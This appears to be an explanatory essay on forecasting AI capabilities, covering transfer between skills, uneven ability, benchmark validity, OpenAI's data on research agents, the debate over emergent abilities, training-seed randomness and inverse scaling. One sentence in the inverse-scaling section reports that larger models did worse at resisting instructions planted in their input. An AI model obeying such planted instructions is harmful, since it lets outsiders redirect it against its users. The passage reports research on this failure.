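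Economists set a stricter test for improvement than engineers do. Baily and colleagues point out that productivity rises only when people get more from the same inputs, so a model that is better just because its developer spent more on training doesn't count. AI meets this test too. The Tribune reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that delivers the company's models to users, cutting the cost of serving them by 20%. OpenAI's first in-house chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text per watt as the commercial systems it was tested against.

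The evidence on follow-on invention is more mixed. Many new products have appeared, from programming assistants to software that turns a doctor's dictation into clinical notes. But the criterion also covers new ways of organizing work, and here Baily and colleagues cite Bresnahan's discouraging finding that early machine learning spread mainly among firms that had been digital from the start and had little to reorganize. Other firms began to catch up almost ten years later. McKinsey reported in 2025 that more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, which fits the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

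Baily and colleagues use three older inventions to explain why the classification matters. If the light bulb raises output by 10% in every workplace that installs it and spreads evenly over ten years, annual economic growth is about one percentage point higher for that decade and then returns to its old rate. The dynamo, which generates electricity, had a longer effect because it prompted further inventions, such as factory layouts without a central system of belts, and each of these started a new round of growth. The compound microscope made research itself more productive. They conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but say that AI may turn out to be no more important than earlier information technology.

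In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova question whether AI is a general-purpose technology. They argue that it is better understood as a large technical system, like a railway or an electricity network, whose parts have to develop together. If they are right, a forecaster should pay less attention to the best model and more to whichever part of the system is lagging, such as the supply of chips or data.

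### Many uses and transferable skill

The dynamo has thousands of uses but only one ability, which is to turn motion into electric current. A technology can therefore be general in the economists' sense without being able to do anything its makers did not intend. Cognitive generality, by contrast, means that skill carries over to tasks a model did not train on. A company could, in principle, build a model with thousands of uses by training it on each one separately, and forecasters who knew the training tasks would then know roughly what the model could do. If skill carries over, they cannot work this out from the training tasks alone.

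OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is good evidence that models are useful for many kinds of work. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, with tasks written by professionals with at least four years' experience. Expert graders compared the work of models and people without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly all sectors in 2025, and that the win rate of OpenAI's models had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. Models did best when the request contained everything they needed to know, and less well in occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on working out what a client really wants. However, a high GDPval score can't show whether a model learned to write sales forecasts by practising them or by practising something else.

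Mathematics and programming are natural places to look for transfer, because developers have concentrated reinforcement learning on them. The cleanest experiment would take two copies of one model, give one extra training in mathematics, and compare them on legal drafting. Comparing a frontier model with its successor is a poor substitute, because the developer will have changed much else as well.

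Skill seems to carry over to closely related tasks, as it apparently did from coding to security in Claude Mythos Preview. But finding a security flaw is so similar to finding an ordinary bug that we can't infer much from this example about less related tasks.

METR, which tests AI models, has compared more distant fields using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth in several fields, but from very different starting points. METR (2026) found that horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision.

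A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the weaker skill is about two years behind. A gap of that size need not mean that transfer has failed completely. The weaker skill may be improving because skill carries over from other fields, or because developers are also training models to use screens. The parallel trends are compatible with either explanation.

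A model's abilities transfer least easily to work that calls for judgement, where no program can check the answer. METR added some tasks of this kind in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in mathematics and programming, which is consistent with these results.

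These results count against the idea that training on checkable problems automatically produces good judgement. They don't show how far models are from good judgement, because a task that every model fails can't reveal which came closest. There are also some signs of good judgement in the AI used inside OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the company's researchers traced the main ideas behind two recent models and attributed most of them to people. But some pretraining specialists had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

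### Uneven ability

In people, many abilities rise together, so a school can learn a lot about a pupil from a few exams. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the lack of this pattern in AI. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* quotes him as saying that "it's not always obvious" which tasks a model will do well and which it will fail.

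Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026, summarised in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, gives many examples of uneven ability. The best models beat human chemists on average on a chemistry test but scored below 20% on replicating astrophysics papers. The top model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In February 2026, a company called Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Forty-two said to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. A follow-up study of six open models found that the short distance influenced their answers 8.7 to 38 times as much as the purpose of the trip did.

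Single examples like these date quickly, and they may be unrepresentative because people share the failures that amuse them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), from a group at Google, is more systematic. It collects 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so a model can't do well by getting just one version of each question right.

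The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. When one success in a group was enough, all five scored 100%. So these five models have the abilities tested but don't perform reliably.

Repetition, rather than a second weakness, explains most of the fall from about 97% to 86%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row right 61% of the time, so the measured drop is about what one would expect from repetition alone, or even smaller. The drop still matters a great deal to anyone who wants to run a model thousands of times a day without checking its work.

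Of the models' wrong answers, 73% were on visual questions, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with these than with text questions. Kojima and colleagues' step-by-step prompt had likewise helped with arithmetic but not with commonsense questions. Extra reasoning is perhaps the most general-purpose improvement developers have found, but its benefits still vary with the type of question.

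Kelly and colleagues included an original question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if failing it would look absurd. Because the questions were not a random sample of easy ones, the test shows that elementary failures persist but not how often an ordinary user will meet one.

### What benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks are biased toward showing rapid progress. METR admits that benchmark developers, itself included, mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. If the developers guess well, scores will rise quickly. The tasks also have to be easy to mark, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes what this leaves out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Real work depends on other work and other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree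 afterwards about whether it was done well.

A benchmark is valid if it measures the ability it claims to measure, and many in medicine don't. R&D World reports on a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Nearly half of the studies relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. Passing a medical exam shows that a model knows medicine, but treating patients also requires noticing what a patient has left out. Exam questions rarely test this because their writers have already picked out the relevant facts.

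Even the length of a task isn't always a good measure of its difficulty for a model. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and a model's chance of completing it. According to METR's note on the result, the cause is still unknown.

Measurements also become less precise as models improve. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, but the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. The model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability.

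### From tests to real research

OpenAI has published the best data on how models do outside benchmarks. It tracks the tasks its researchers give to coding agents and estimates the share that the agents complete. From March to October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

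The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others given in the Russian report and in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
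| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Developers train their models heavily on programming, yet the two lowest figures are for kinds of programming. This may be partly because these tasks are longer or harder than the others. But someone who knew only that the agents were excellent programmers would probably have got this ranking wrong.

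OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, explains that an AI classifier judges task outcomes and that the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also found that a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so the rise in success may not come from better models alone.

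#### Naam's critique

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that the famous charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimates the 80% horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete 80% of the time. It is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, after he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for similar data from Google. The horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

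Some of the gap comes from different ways of timing the work. METR's times are for someone with little knowledge of the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own systems well. Naam acknowledges this and says an expert might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold correction would cut the gaps to about threefold and fourfold, which is still large.

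His choice of an 80% success rate also matters. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of work and completed 80% of 16-minute tasks, it would complete only about 8% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. Success therefore falls much more slowly with length than it would at a constant failure rate, which suggests that many failures have little to do with task length. For example, an agent that misunderstands a vague request will fail at a short task as easily as a long one.

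This makes the 80% horizon very sensitive to bad requests. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible as stated, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but nobody knows exactly how large it should be. At a 50% success rate, the same data would give a horizon of hours.

OpenAI's data directly support Naam's claim that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what an agent will reliably do in a real workplace, and METR's own warnings are consistent with it. His claim about slow growth is weaker because it is based on a few months when the mix of delegated tasks was probably changing and success on longer tasks was rising quickly.

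Unreliable agents can still make a substantial difference to research, because someone who spots a failure quickly can discard it and keep the rest. By October the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of agents a day, and more than two thirds of researchers there were running at least four at once. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration there.

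### What generality does to prediction

A developer might test a model on 50 skills, such as summarising, planning and finding errors. Users will apply those skills in, say, 40 fields and with ten tools, which makes 20,000 combinations. The 50 tests would be enough if skills carried over perfectly, because a model that could plan in one field could plan in all of them. If skills didn't carry over at all, the developer wouldn't need to test for unexpected abilities, because the model could do only what it had been trained to do.

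The evidence points to something in between, which is the hardest case to forecast. Enough skill carries over for models to acquire abilities that nobody trained, but too little for testers to predict which ones from the abilities they have tested. As a result, users learn what a model can and cannot do before testers do. Kelly and colleagues began their list of elementary failures by collecting social media posts from people who had already run into them. Unexpected successes are harder to collect this way, since a user who discovers something dangerous or profitable has less reason to post it.

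Forecasters can still make reasonable guesses about untested abilities. A model is more likely to succeed at a task if the task resembles something developers train on, a program can check the result, and the request contains all the necessary information. Finding security flaws, which Mythos does well, meets all three conditions. This rule is rough, though. Writing code for the systems that run models also resembles what developers train on, but OpenAI's agents failed at three quarters of those tasks.

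## Whether individual abilities appear suddenly

Forecasters who can guess which tasks the next AI model might manage still have to guess when a model will start to manage them. They get plenty of warning if scores rise a little with each new model. But many people think AI abilities appear suddenly, so that a score could stay at zero for five models and then jump with the sixth, giving no warning.

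*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea that abilities appear suddenly its current form. In its graphs, scores for an emergent ability stay at the level of guessing as training compute increases, then rise sharply.

Wei and colleagues mostly gathered results that other researchers had published for models from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic. In the basic setting, a model sees a few solved examples in its prompt and gets no extra training. They also counted techniques, such as step-by-step prompting, that help only above a certain size. These are some of the points at which they placed the change (LaMDA and PaLM are Google models):

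| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining from a scratchpad on eight-digit sums | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Gaining from written steps on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
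| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The highest threshold in the table is about 28,000 times the lowest, so models do not become capable of everything at one particular size.

Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how easily people can misread a lack of improvement as models grow. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at full size. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained a model that beat chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

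The thresholds also depend on the model. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, until another team found that it helped an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. A published threshold therefore shows that a certain size was enough for one model, and later models may well need fewer parameters.

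### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that researchers create many of these jumps by the way they mark the answers. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

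| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens in a 10-token answer, on average | 10-token answers fully correct | 100-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

Counting wrong tokens shows the model already improving in the first two rows, while accepting only perfect 100-token answers shows no visible improvement until the third. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not really true, but it reproduces the shape of the published graphs quite well.

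"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are marked. It marks GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems in two ways. When only fully correct answers count, performance on the longer answers jumps as the models get larger. The jump disappears when the score is the number of tokens that need to be added, deleted or changed to correct each answer.

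Small tests added to the impression that abilities appear suddenly. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, which looks the same as having no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance.

On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the jumps that people had identified came from two of 39 scoring rules. One rule requires the answer to match the target exactly. The other gives a mark on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. Under this second rule, a model that raises the right option from 48% to 52% on a two-option question goes from no marks to full marks. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the right option's probability, moves only from 0.27 to 0.23. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier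 score to LaMDA models, the models' jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also made an ability seem to appear suddenly by changing how they measured it. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures do so with steadily less error as they grow. When the researchers counted a picture as rebuilt only if its error fell below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly.

This is convincing evidence that a jump on a graph need not reflect a jump in the model's ability. There is weaker evidence that the underlying ability improves smoothly, at least for arithmetic. OpenAI offered only four sizes of GPT-3 at the time, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so no scoring rule could show whether ability rose steeply somewhere between those two sizes.

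People also drew a much stronger conclusion than the experiments support. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, covered the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some of the reported emergent abilities looked like mirages, but said they were not claiming that language models cannot have such abilities.

### What smoother scores leave unexplained

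For some tasks, partial credit is meaningless. An encryption key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the data, and a program with one wrong character may not run. If only the complete answer is useful, a jump in the all-or-nothing score is a real jump in what people can do with the model. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best scoring rule depends on what people want.

A forecaster may still be able to predict such a jump by tracking the accuracy of each step. OpenAI used much the same idea to forecast GPT-4's coding score, extrapolating the logarithm of the pass rate. But small errors in the forecast compound over a long answer, as they would over the 50 steps of a network attack.

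Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict from training compute. In 2024 the same three researchers and several others studied these tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On a test of school science, the probability that models gave to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the share fell to about 40%.

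The Brier score hardly helped, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This weakens the 2023 paper's advice that continuous scores are probably better for forecasting, because a score that looks smooth can still be unpredictable. Averaging over many questions doesn't make scores predictable either. When probability shifts between two wrong options, the model loses a mark only if one of them overtakes the right answer, so the shifts don't cancel out.

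#### Loss thresholds

Some jumps also seem to remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. When the text collection and model design were kept fixed, models with the same loss performed equally well, whether they were large models trained on little text or small ones trained on a lot. On certain tasks, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell below a particular value. This happened with both continuous and all-or-nothing scores.

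Loss thresholds may help explain why size thresholds keep moving, since a better-trained model can reach the same loss with fewer parameters. They also make forecasting easier, because once researchers know the threshold for an ability, they can use a scaling law to estimate which future model will cross it. However, they can find the threshold only by observing a model that crosses it, so they can't use this method to forecast an ability that no model has shown. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) add in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that the link between loss and ability can disappear when the task differs from the training data.

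### One size, many outcomes

Both sides of the dispute usually had only one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models. Runs at each size used the same data and settings and differed only in the seed, which determines the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, each from a different random seed. At many sizes, some models learned a method that worked on the longer numbers, others did not, and few had results in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched from failure to success at one particular size.

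Gradually changing odds can look like a jump. Suppose that at five increasing model sizes, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs learn a task, and the rest fail completely. A company that trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success, and a 41% chance of seeing at least one larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded. Another company with the same designs could see the switch at a different size, and both might conclude that they had found the size at which the ability appears.

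Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the model's loss on the token it predicted worst, and the runs still formed two groups. The scoring therefore did not create the split, and each run had either learned the method or failed to learn it. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation does not cover this case.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one change with size was abrupt. Single-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, although they did perfectly on sums of familiar length. With the width fixed, successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. The task therefore has a minimum size, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so someone with one run per size would probably miss it.

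#### Do language models behave the same way?

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a substitute. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open Chinese model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

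| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Result across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

Since guessing scores 25%, the models near zero were not giving answers in the required form. Much of the apparent leap in knowledge here therefore comes from models learning to answer with a letter from A to D. A model three times larger, trained on the 10% mixture, always learned to do this. The loss on MMLU questions also split into groups, while the loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump. A company that tracked only its training loss could not have told that its model was in the worse group.

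Results can also vary more between training runs when models are larger. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fit both the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder rule based on word order. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that tell the rules apart, which means they applied neither consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% because they had learned the grammatical rule, and some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule.

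If frontier models behave like this, even an ideal forecast of a new ability could only give a probability, and the absence of the ability in one model would not mean that other models of its size cannot have it. It is unknown whether frontier models do behave this way. Nobody has trained one 80 times, and in several of these experiments the largest models succeeded almost every time.

### What changes inside the model

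In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside a model that underlies a new ability. They studied Pythia, a set of open models with 154 saved checkpoints from each training run, using ten random seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

Their main task was simple repetition. The model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. The researchers counted the ability as present if the right number was the model's most likely next token at the end of training. They then searched back through the checkpoints to find when this first became true.

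Some of the smallest models never learned the task, depending on the seed, but at 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot by seed among models of the same size. In one run that the researchers followed closely, the probability of the right number stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

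To find the cause, they examined the attention heads. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Before the change, two of the important heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated its weight on the previous token, and the other on the token the model needed to copy.

This coincidence could not show which change caused the other, so Baherwani and colleagues ran a patching test:

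1. They took the first checkpoint with the ability and the last one without it.
2. They gave the later checkpoint the prompt and recorded the attention weights of every head.
3. They gave the earlier checkpoint the same prompt, but forced one head to use the weights recorded from the later one. Everything else stayed as it was.
4. They noted how much this raised the probability of the right answer, and repeated the process for every head.
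5. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effects and forced them all at once.

With these heads patched, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could. It already had nearly everything the task required but was drawing on the wrong tokens. Patching fewer heads helped less, so the ability depended on several heads working together. The test also worked on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

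The sudden rise in probability is slightly weaker evidence of a sudden advance than it looks, because probability rises exponentially as loss falls. If the loss on the right token fell evenly from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and 0, the token's probability would rise from 0.03% to 0.2%, 2%, 14% and 100%. A graph of probability alone could therefore make steady progress look like a jump, much as all-or-nothing marking does.

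#### Why the learning is abrupt

The researchers largely answer this objection with experiments on artificial tasks, in which the loss itself stayed flat and then dropped. In one task, a model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is odd or even, and the model has to discover which three.

Partial progress on this task doesn't lower the loss. A model that has found two of the three right bits still has a 50% chance of being wrong, because the third bit can flip the answer. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and only one lowers the loss. When the attention heads find the right combination, the loss on that output bit falls almost at once. The model's total loss therefore falls in a series of drops whose order depends on the random seed.

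Medium-sized patterns were the hardest to learn, probably in large part because there are more of them. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits from 16 but only one way to choose all 16. Longer inputs were also harder. In another task, each cell of a row changes according to its immediate neighbours. Models learned this kind of rule on shorter rows but made no progress in 10,000 training steps on rows of 512 cells.

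When Baherwani and colleagues then nudged the attention heads towards the correct pattern, the flat stretch disappeared and the models learned both tasks quickly and smoothly. This is strong evidence that the search for the pattern caused the delay. Adding more heads also helped, perhaps because each one gives the model another chance to find the pattern.

All the Pythia models in the study have fewer than half a billion parameters, and repeating a string is a very simple ability. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more complex abilities appear in the same way. Many of them may depend on dozens of patterns, and could then improve in small steps that look gradual.

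### Forecasting the moment of emergence

If an ability needs several internal parts, one part may form early enough to give a warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested this on "induction", the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared, the model can predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. In small models, induction needs two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer records which token (a word or part of a word) came before each token. The head in the later layer uses these records to find where the current token appeared before, and copies the token that followed it.

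Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language. The models differed only in their random seeds, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when an early attention head had clearly begun to attend to the previous token, typically 975 steps before the ability appeared. The models acquired induction in almost exactly the order in which their alarms went off (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on training loss matched the order equally well but gave only about 50 steps' warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

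Howe fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new runs, because a rule is easy to fit to results that are already known. For each run, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which the ability would appear. The predictions were correct for all ten runs with a wider model and sparser repetition, and for nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

Howe also looked for conditions under which the rule fails and found two. In a language where attending to the previous token is useful even without induction, the early head formed in all ten models that could never learn induction, causing false alarms. Requiring an early sign of copying behaviour as well removed these false alarms. In the second case, halving the learning rate more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the ability, so a forecast of "975 steps from now" would have been wrong.

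A proportional rule did better. Across 80 runs, the alarm came on average about 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared, so a forecaster can multiply the time of the alarm by 1.19 to estimate that point. An alarm at step 5,000 gives a forecast of about step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. This rule was right in all five runs of a further test. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a rule that was right only 70% of the time would still get all five right about one time in six.

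Howe states that none of this establishes a method for frontier models. The forecaster has to name the ability beforehand and know what precedes it inside the model, and nobody knows this for most of the abilities that people worry about. Measuring false alarms requires extra runs in which the ability cannot form, but a frontier developer typically has a single run. In public models of up to about a billion parameters, the early head did form before induction, but their makers saved too few checkpoints and seeds to test the forecasts properly.

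The method also shows only when a known ability appears within a training run that has already begun. It cannot show which abilities a larger model will have, which is the question most forecasters ask.

### When larger models do worse

In all these cases, the score is assumed to go up eventually. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the largest trained with about 100,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

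One winning task asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios". Small models usually copy the mistake, but larger ones more often correct it to "priors", apparently because they have learned the patterns of normal English more strongly. In another task, the prompt redefines π as 462, and larger models are more likely to keep using the ordinary value. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

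McKenzie and colleagues trace the failures to four causes. Larger models may repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt, or imitate bad reasoning in their training data. They may also solve an easier problem that resembles the one they were given, or follow examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading.

Some of the downward trends later reversed. Performance on several of the tasks improved again with Google's much larger PaLM models, and performance on the betting task Hindsight Neglect improved with GPT-4. The opposite happened on a task that tests whether a model follows instructions planted in its input, where performance first improved with size and then declined. A forecaster who extrapolated a smooth curve from the smaller models' results would have got the direction wrong.

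A flat average can hide changes like these. Suppose a test is half easy questions and half hard ones, and a larger model falls from 70% to 60% on the easy half while rising from 25% to 35% on the hard half. The total stays at 47.5%. If the next model recovers on the easy questions, the total jumps, even though scores on both halves were already changing. Berti and colleagues describe real tests with this pattern. Chance differences between runs can also hide improvement. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that at some model sizes, average accuracy fell only because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving.

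The contest rewarded people for finding inverse scaling, so its results don't show how common inverse scaling is. No entry met the standard for the larger prizes, and most abilities improve with model size.

### Which kinds of suddenness survive

The best-supported kind of sudden change is the abrupt learning of a narrow skill within a single training run. Researchers see it even with continuous measures, have found its cause in several cases, and can make the skill appear earlier in training by supplying the missing attention patterns. So far, all of this evidence comes from small models. The claim that some abilities require a minimum model size also holds, at least for simple tasks that a shallower network cannot learn.

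Jumps in usefulness are also real on tasks where a nearly correct answer is useless. They may be the most important kind in practice, and they do not require a sudden change inside the model.

The evidence counts against the popular view that an ability appears suddenly at a fixed model size. The size at which it appears depends on the data, the model's design, the scoring rule and the random seed, and smaller models often acquire the same ability later. Much of the original list is unresolved. Berti and colleagues, following the complexity researchers David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, would call an ability emergent only if researchers could identify an internal mechanism that explains it. Researchers have never applied that test to most of the 137 abilities that Wei has catalogued.

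Whether an ability looks sudden also depends on how narrowly people define it. Baherwani and colleagues found that within the repetition task, the same model learned different strings at different times. Averaged over thousands of strings, the model's progress would look much smoother. A broad score such as MMLU can hide abrupt learning in the same way.

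## Whether the frontier as a whole moves in jumps

Abrupt gains in narrow skills make the frontier as a whole jump only if many happen at once, for example because a developer found a much better training method or trained a much larger model. To find out whether this has happened, researchers need a scale for comparing a model from 2022 with one from 2026.

### How researchers put different models on one scale

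No single benchmark can do this. The ones that were hard for GPT-3.5 are now saturated, and GPT-3.5 would score close to zero on the hardest ones in use today. The research organization Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different exams. The method assumes that:

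chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this formula to individual questions to build an index for mathematics. The Capabilities Index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks.

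A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose a is 1 throughout. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A better model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, so it is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore three units above the easy one. If a new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, it is one unit above that benchmark and four units above the old model.

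These units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The other scores are estimates. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, and the original GPT-4 scores 125.8, with a range of 114.6 to 132.7. Even for a recent model, the range covers about seven points, or nearly half a year of progress at recent rates, so a single model a few points above the trend is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

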